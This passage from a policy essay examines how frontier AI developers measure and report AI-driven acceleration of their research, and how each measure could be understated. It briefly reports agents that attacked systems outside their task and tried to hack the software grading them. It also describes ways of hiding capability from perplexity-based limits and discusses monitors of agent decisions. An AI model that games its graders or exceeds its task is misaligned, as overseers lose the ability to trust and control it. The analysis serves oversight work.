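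$$p\,(a-b)\,S \ge (a-b)\,W, \quad\text{so}\quad S \ge \frac{W}{p}$$

The required length of a stop order doesn't depend on the size of the speedup. If the wait is 60 days and the chance of detection is one in five, the order has to last 300 days, whether a day of progress is worth $1 million or $1 billion. This is an advantage because the overseer needs to estimate only *p*, the chance of detection.

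The calculation assumes that the speedup the developer loses is as large as the one it gained through concealment. By the time an overseer discovers the concealment, the developer may have moved on to another model, so the ban has to cover whichever model it is using by then. A 300-day ban could also harm a government that relies on the same company for cyber defence. If developers expect the government to back down after a month, the ban will deter them only as much as a one-month ban would.

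Lost contracts can cost a company more than fines. If a company sells $40 billion a year and 2% of that goes to one government, a year's exclusion from that government's contracts would cost it $800 million in revenue, though less in profit. But exclusion would do little to deter a developer with few public customers, and a government with few alternative suppliers would be reluctant to use it.

### Making officers sign

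The people who decide what to report receive only part of the gain, so a much smaller penalty can deter them if they bear it personally. An executive who would receive 1% of a $100 million gain stands to make $1 million, so at a one-in-five chance of detection, a personal loss worth $5 million is enough to deter them.

The American model for this is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful. Certification also makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because the officers vouch for the controls that are supposed to bring them information.

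There is some evidence that the law changed behaviour. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* that companies' use of accounting judgements to make their profits look better had risen steadily from 1987 and fell after the act. But "real" earnings management, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to reach a profit target, rose at the same time, so companies seem to have replaced one method with the other. The act also created a new regulator for auditors and strengthened internal controls, so these changes can't all be attributed to certification.

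A narrower test came in the summer of 2002, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors barely reacted, whether or not a company's officers had certified on time. This suggests that investors learned little from the certifications. The finding is weaker evidence about AI developers, because outsiders know much less about their internal research than about a listed company's accounts.

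Prosecutors can fail to convict an executive even after a serious fraud. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Several of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy, who argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud.

Prosecutors would find it even harder to prove that an officer lied about acceleration, because a figure like 1.8x is an estimate and the officer can claim to have believed it. It would make more sense for officers to certify plain facts, such as which methods the company used and that the report includes every estimate it made. Developers would probably still respond with a version of the switch that Cohen and colleagues found, such as moving work between teams or relabeling it until the certified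 method gave a low answer.

The economists Angelucci and Han identify a further weakness of personal penalties in their analysis of corporate crime. A penalty on the company affects its owners directly, but a penalty on employees affects the owners only through wages, because staff want more pay for taking the risk. A developer with $100 million to gain could afford the extra pay, though compensating someone for a prison sentence is much harder.

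### How far to trust the numbers

The $100 million in the example is arbitrary, and the true gain could be far larger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. If a hidden lead of a month or two added only 1% to such a valuation, *G* would be $12.5 billion. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $62.5 billion, well over a year's revenue at OpenAI's third-quarter rate. A developer that expected its lead to make it dominant might not be deterred by any fine, because it would doubt that anyone could still collect it.

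A company's reports also depend on individual employees, who may not weigh *G* against *pF*. A research manager may choose a low estimate to avoid paperwork, without anyone considering what the company gains from it, and may never be affected by a fine that shareholders pay years later. Other staff may object to a false report however profitable it is. The model is therefore a better guide to a company's incentives than to what its employees will do.

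Reputation could matter more than any of these penalties. If the company suffers a reputational loss *L* on top of the fine, the condition becomes $p(F+L) \ge G$. With a $1 million fine, a $100 million gain and a one-in-five chance of detection, *L* has to be at least $499 million, which is only 0.04% of $1.25 trillion. A scandal that made customers or investors even slightly warier would cost the company far more than the fine. However, investors would also learn from the scandal that the company's research was faster than they had thought, which might cancel the damage.

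## Measures of acceleration and how each can be understated

An overseer needs a true figure to punish a developer for underreporting its acceleration, and there is no agreed way to calculate one. Applying even Anthropic's 2x threshold requires deciding what counts as a year of progress, which past period to compare with, and how much of the speedup came from AI rather than from more computing power. The developer currently makes all of these decisions.

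These choices can change the reported figure substantially. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. A developer with those findings could defend reporting 2x, 1.6x if it credited AI with 60% of the increase, or 1.3x if it preferred the cautious end of the range.

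### Faster tasks and faster progress

People often treat the time AI saves on a task as if it were acceleration. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work of building a model go four times as fast and leaves the other 40% as it was. The whole job then takes 0.4 + 0.15 of the time it used to, so the acceleration is

$$\frac{1}{0.4 + \frac{0.6}{4}} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

If AI instantly did the tasks that used to take 60% of research time, and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 2.5 times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, the people reviewing code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

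Near a threshold of 2x, the formula is very sensitive to the share of work that AI speeds up. With the same fourfold gain, acceleration is 1.6x if that share is half and 2x if it is two-thirds. A developer can therefore stay under the threshold by reporting a share of 60% instead of 67%, and I doubt many regulators could prove the lower figure wrong.

A developer can also get a low number from the same facts by mistake. The 60% is the work's share of staff time before AI sped it up. Afterwards, that work takes 0.15 out of a total of 0.55, or about 27% of staff time. A developer that measures how its staff spend their time now and puts 27% into the formula gets less than 1.3x instead of 1.8x. An overseer therefore has to know both the share and whether the developer measured it before or after AI sped up the work.

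### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list of things to measure, with 14 metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given performance |
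| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI subverts research |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; distribution of computing power; computing power's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

Most of these metrics track how much work AI does or how well people supervise it. Only a few relate to the speed of progress, and none measures acceleration directly, since even a fall in the computing power needed for a given result could come from human ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric is enough and recommend reading several together.

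They also suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as industry-wide averages. An average protects trade secrets, but regulators couldn't use it to enforce a threshold on individual developers. If four developers spend 10% of their computing power on automated research and a fifth spends 60%, the average is 20%, which hides the developer at 60%.

### Where the computing power goes

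A developer that hands research to AI agents will probably use more of its computing power for inference (running trained models rather than training them) inside the company, so how it divides its computing power is a useful sign of automation. Chan and colleagues think companies could track this fairly easily.

The raw numbers on computing use come from the developer's own machines, but developers still need to build systems to label each job. An agent that fixes a bug in the training code could be doing research or maintenance. When an agent designs and launches an experiment, most of the computing power may go to training a small model, which counts as training. A developer whose agents run nearly all its experiments could therefore truthfully report that inference uses a modest share of its computing power.

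Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose a narrower version, the share of internal inference that goes to models that do sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. Developers may measure inference in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

A developer that can choose the unit can make its strongest model's share of use look much smaller. Suppose that model handles 20% of the tokens and needs four times as much chip time per token as the others. It then uses half of the chip time, but the developer can report 20%. The developer can also choose which month the figure covers by choosing when to publish. Fixing the unit and the dates in the rule would prevent both and add almost no burden.

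### Time records and staff surveys

Chan and colleagues also propose software that logs how researchers spend their time. The developer chooses the categories, so a researcher who supervises six agents might appear in the log as "reviewing code" for eight hours. That entry would be accurate but wouldn't show what the agents produced. Staff may also object to being monitored, which gives the developer a respectable reason never to collect the data.

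Surveys are easier to run. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

Every part of that question affects the answer. A developer that wanted a smaller figure could ask staff to compare the new model with the previous one. If the old model made people three times as productive as they were without AI and the new one four times, the reported gain would be 1.33x. The developer could also survey people far from the research, or ask about the whole working week, including meetings. Or it could publish the 4x figure but discount it, reasonably arguing that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

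### Controlled trials

The best-known evidence for that last point comes from a randomised trial by METR. It decided by chance which tasks experienced open-source developers could use early-2025 AI models for, then compared how long the two sets of tasks took. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that it had slowed them down by 19%.

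That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which more recent models sped developers up materially. But METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable, for reasons that should worry anyone who wants the law to require such trials.

Some developers declined to join a trial, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. If two tasks each take a day without AI, and AI speeds one up fourfold and the other by a factor of 1.2, the measured speedup across both is about 1.85x. If the participant keeps the first task out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1.2x.

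The other difficulty is that people now run several agents at once. Suppose someone has three tasks that would each take an hour and a half by hand, and sets three agents on them at the same time. Each agent takes two hours. Timed individually, each task took a third longer. But the person finished four and a half hours of work in two, a speedup of 2.25x.

Both problems push the result down, and METR ran into them without wanting a low number. A developer that wants a low number can copy the old design and report what it finds. It can also choose which tasks to test. Chan and colleagues note that some work, such as ambiguous problems that take a long time, favours teams that include people, while well-defined work suits AI alone. They add that results depend on the human participants' skill, so a trial that recruits only the best engineers will tend to make AI look less useful.

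### Permission lists

A permission list records which actions AI systems may take alone and which need a person's approval. Its big advantage over the other measures is that employees work under it every day and would notice if the published version were false. An overseer can also interpret it without resolving disputes about productivity.

A list of what AI may do leaves out how often it does those things and how carefully anyone checks. "A human approves every change to the training code" is true whether the human spends an hour on each change or ten seconds. A developer that wants to appear less automated can keep the approval step and let it become a formality. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its codebase before they go in, so a developer that reports its code as "reviewed" also needs to define whether a human or an AI reviewed it.

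Charnock and colleagues would also ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews and by what methods, and whether models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. The second question should instead ask how running time is distributed across sessions of different lengths. If 95 sessions last five minutes each and five last 40 hours each, the developer can say that its models generally run for minutes, although the long sessions make up 96% of the running time.

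### What Anthropic published in September

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

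According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it ran fully autonomously. The scale used for these figures, which the research group Epoch AI proposed, has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

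To place its work on the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

This measure is much harder to game than a survey, and the company published a steep rise that it could have kept quiet. But a developer could still understate the result, because it writes the instructions for the model that grades the tasks, and the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement. If every category counts equally, a developer could also lower the total by splitting the work that people still do into many categories and grouping the automated work into a few.

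The index also can't be converted into an acceleration figure. If shares of tasks are treated as shares of working time, and the 26% that Claude leads takes no time, acceleration is 1/0.74, or about 1.35x, when everything else runs at its old pace. If the 64% in which AI collaborates without leading also goes twice as fast, acceleration is 1/(0.32 + 0.10), or about 2.4x. Both figures are consistent with the published shares, and the threshold lies between them.

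The oversight figures cover more than a billion agent decisions in August. A live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second system, which examines finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check and sent roughly the 50 most urgent to people. I find the low blocking rate mildly reassuring at best, because a monitor that misses most bad behaviour would also block few decisions.

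Anthropic measured how its computing power was split between AI development and safety research over a single week, 13 to 20 July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the split doesn't measure Anthropic's overall effort on safety. One week is also a short sample, so a large training run would dominate the total if it was running at the time. A developer that knows its training schedule in advance could choose which week to measure.

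### OpenAI's loss curve

All the measures so far concern how a developer works. Another approach is to measure only how quickly its models improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), presents a curve meant to do this.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as mathematics and coding and gets rewards for success. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, at position $i$ of a test text with $N$ tokens, the loss is

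$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so each can be computed from the other, and lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this stage, which makes loss a natural measure for comparing developers. The essay proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki acknowledges that competitors can see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stands.

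The loss curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This isn't a 7x acceleration. Larger training runs also lower the loss, with or without help from AI, and the earlier rate is a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the curve changes little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Loss alone therefore misses most of the improvement that users of the models saw in those years. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher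 Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of the measurement, but OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised Pachocki for sharing the data, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported these drawbacks with figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*.

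Loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan thinks a developer could also change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong, and so escape a limit based on loss while giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers to put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

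*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very simple way to make a model look less capable when measured by perplexity. A developer could train the model never to produce the letter Z. The model would be nearly as capable as before, but because it would give Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite. An auditor would catch this at once, though subtler versions surely exist. Larsen et al. would want technically skilled auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

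Even honest figures are hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently and loss is averaged per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one developer's system splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 1.2, and if the other's splits it into 150, the loss is 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make its models look closer to any limit than they are. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike the proposal, although Kaplan's arguments don't depend on it. An overseer could remove the distortion by dividing total loss by the number of words, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set.

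I find the published curve believable because OpenAI released it voluntarily, despite some disadvantage to itself, and it made the company look fast. A developer about to hit a binding limit would have an incentive to look slow, so its curve would deserve much less trust. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because a concrete number is harder to game than a developer's own argument that its model is safe, and others could amend the standard as tricks were discovered.

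### Tests that run out

Kaplan wants developers to track capability after all training is complete, as well as loss. This again relies on tests of the finished model, which outsiders can run themselves. But the strongest models score close to the maximum on these tests.

METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the tests contained few tasks long enough to defeat the model. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, and at that rate it would take more than 14 months to go from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer doubled its rate of progress for half a year, the change might still fall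 within the margin of error.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that developers justify deploying a model partly by pointing to an upper bound on its risk. A test that the model has nearly saturated can't provide that bound. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that capabilities kept growing exponentially on some tasks, but that models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse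 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both findings matter for acceleration because judgement is the part of research that AI speeds up least, and it corresponds to the 40% in the earlier calculation. A developer courting investors can point to the coding results, while one near a threshold can point to the failures of judgement. Charnock and colleagues allow this kind of selection when they ask developers for scores on "a few public benchmarks you consider especially relevant" to automating AI research. They suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that both may be close to their ceiling. Once a model reaches the ceiling, its successor gets the same score however much better it is, so a developer can report flat scores without manipulating them.

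## Company rules on internal use

A developer that measures how much AI speeds up its research usually also decides what it must do about the result. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted eight that named conditions for halting a model's development. For daily internal use, a company also needs a usage policy that sets out who may do what with its unreleased models.

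Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer whose AI can dramatically speed up AI research adopt a policy on internal use, with controls that would stop even the chief executive from getting around it. But Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Access, tasks, permissions and exceptions

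Using a newly trained model for research is different from handling its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone holding them could copy and run. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026), the company planned in October 2024 to give staff only temporary access to the weights, after they gave a justification and got approval.

AI agents, as well as staff, now use companies' internal models. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which Claude starts most agents and people step in only for exceptions. He put Anthropic one stage short of this and moving towards it, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). At that stage, a list of approved employees would miss most of the model's users, so the policy has to make a named person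 responsible for every agent, including agents that other agents started.

The policy also has to list permitted tasks. A cautious developer could allow safety testing immediately and hold back work on the next model's capabilities until after a review. The boundary between safety and capabilities work matters most for acceleration, but it is easy to blur because a tool that runs experiments faster helps both.

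Permissions determine how much the model can do alone. A model that can only suggest code saves a researcher some typing, while one that can edit the training code and launch experiments can keep working overnight. Tight permissions therefore slow the developer's research, and researchers with deadlines will ask for exceptions.

Some controls block an action and others only record it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), blocking classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes as controls that block, and automated monitoring of past activity as one that records. Recording doesn't slow staff down, but they learn of a problem only after the model has caused it. Human review takes the most staff time, and it may already be getting less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code rose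 while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

The head of the research team is probably the worst person to grant exceptions, despite being the natural choice, because they benefit when research goes faster. It would be better to give this power to someone outside the team, and to record a reason and an expiry date for each exception.

A safeguard can also be missing for a whole group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself. A daily automatic count of which safeguards had run on which chats could have exposed the gap within days.

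### Three thresholds for research automation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The table shows Anthropic's July 2026 version and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | What counts as crossing | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, outside review of risk reports |
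| OpenAI | "High": every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | High: security controls during development and safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
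| Google DeepMind | AI has pushed AI progress substantially above historical rates, or could automate any Google team that works on improving AI at similar cost | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a documented safety argument before large-scale internal use |

Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds. A developer whose research runs at three times its normal speed has passed Anthropic's threshold but is well short of the fivefold speed at which OpenAI's Critical level begins.

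Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed of progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The speed must double relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

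No fixed test determines whether a model has reached one of Anthropic's thresholds. In October 2024, the company gave up prespecified evaluations for them and committed instead to arguing that each model was far enough away. It now says it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide. That is reasonable because models quickly saturate tests, but it leaves the decision to people weighing weak evidence. When METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

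### Loosening and tightening since 2023

The biggest change came in February 2026. Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough from a threshold or the required safeguards were in place. This applied even to models it never released. The company also promised to meet its safety standards whatever its competitors did.

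On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it harder and harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced fixed requirements with public goals and separated the company's own plans from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

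*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the think tank GovAI, judged it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that a company won't follow. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Both points are fair. They also mean that the earlier rule was weaker than it looked, and that Anthropic dropped it when it was close to becoming burdensome.

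Later revisions narrowed the threshold itself. Version 3.0 set it at compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 ruled out that reading on 2 April. Under the discarded reading, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced five days later, would have crossed the threshold. The new reading is better, because doubling the input to research doesn't double the progress. But it also suited the company, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided the change.

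In July, Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic's threshold compares progress with the best past pace without AI, rather than the pace that would be possible without AI today. Suppose a developer's best pace without AI was 1 unit of progress a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so it would now manage only 0.6 without AI, but with AI it manages 1.5. AI has made its research 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, yet the developer doesn't meet the threshold because 1.5 is less than twice its old record. The company explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress that is only holding steady may continue to do so. That aim is coherent, but an overseer who wants to know how much AI is contributing to the research needs the 2.5 figure.

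The historical baseline also leaves room for judgement. Suppose a developer's pace was 1 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. If 2025 counts as a year without significant help from AI, and its pace lasted long enough to qualify as the baseline, the speedup is 1.6x. If AI was already helping significantly in 2025, the baseline is the 2024 pace and the speedup is 2.4x. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that its own speedup in 2025 had come from factors other than AI.

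Other revisions tightened the policy. Anthropic must now disclose that a redaction exists, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can demand outside review of a risk report. But the July version loosened the rule on staff access, requiring Anthropic to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees rather than to everyone with regular clearance.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

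The August report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. It revealed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Staff were using Model 2, the stronger one, heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release it. Without the report, the public would probably not have known that the company was doing its research with a model better than any it sold.

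Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the document reassuring overall because it admitted so much that the company did not have to disclose. That judgment assumes Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check.

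Anthropic stated more definitely in the published version than in the private one that the speedup was below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2x, thought this more likely too high than too low, and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private indicators, which is 1.5% below 2x.

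The public statement was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out the doubt, which was the most important thing for anyone monitoring the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

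### Crossing the line, and what it cost

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

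Anthropic's policy lets it act on a forecast, and it did, whereas a developer bent on concealment would have waited for proof. But the forecasts are not public, and METR lists them among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. It may matter that the news came out in a document for which investors can sue if it omits required information, because a risk report carries no comparable legal liability.

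Crossing the threshold seems to have placed little burden on Anthropic under its own policy. The accompanying plans are sensible. They include ambitious security research and what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. But none of them requires the company to stop or slow its use of AI in research. The waiting period and training delay that Anthropic announced at the end of November were voluntary.

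The policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. A further commitment applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk themselves. Anthropic can rarely have either kind of evidence because developers' best models are hidden from one another, so these commitments will rarely apply.

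### Testing whether people still understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has set a level at which those figures trigger limits. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research, and even at 60% the company would have had no preset duty to act differently. Its threshold concerns the pace of progress, which it judges separately.

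A proposed alternative, the comprehension audit, doesn't need an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Independent auditors embedded in the company choose a piece of research, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment, and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral thesis defence. AI assistance isn't allowed. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and be familiar with the main findings. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field knows. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as some responsible person understands each key aspect.

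A team that fails must pause the work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. The team can appeal. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases.

Auditors can limit the effort by checking a random sample of a team's work. If the team doesn't understand 40% of its work, the chance that ten random audits all miss the problem is $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%. If the share is 10%, the chance rises to $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so auditors would need many more samples to catch modest lapses.

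Audits that ask researchers to explain their work would be harder for a developer to game than a survey, because researchers who don't understand the work would struggle to explain it. An AI model could still coach them before the meeting, and the auditors would then be testing what they had learned that week rather than what they knew when they approved the work. Very short notice would make coaching harder. The audits would guard against people losing control of the research, which may be the more important danger, but an overseer couldn't use them to measure how fast it is going, since a team can understand everything it does and still work four times as fast as it would without AI.

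### A rule that stops at the release

In September 2026, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Shelving a flagship product costs revenue and gives rivals an opening, so the decision is good evidence that a company's own rules can constrain it.

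The decision stopped a release, but not necessarily internal use. A model prone to deception is just as untrustworthy when the developer's own researchers rely on it, and a company can recoup some of the cost of a cancelled launch by using the model to build its successor. Unreleased models have already done damage. According to Amodei, in the incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them.

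*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and reserve them for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, many of them plainly worried, so it is better evidence that the debate exists than of how it will end. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

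A framework whose strictest duties begin at release makes it less burdensome to keep a model for internal use. The developer loses sales but still gets the research speedup, and outsiders lose their chance to examine the model. OpenAI's Critical level avoids this problem by requiring safeguards during development, but it applies only once research is fully automated or five times faster.

Legal enforcement doesn't solve the problem either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes vague promises safer to publish than precise ones. Anthropic addresses such laws in separate compliance documents, so it could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

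### Harder to bend

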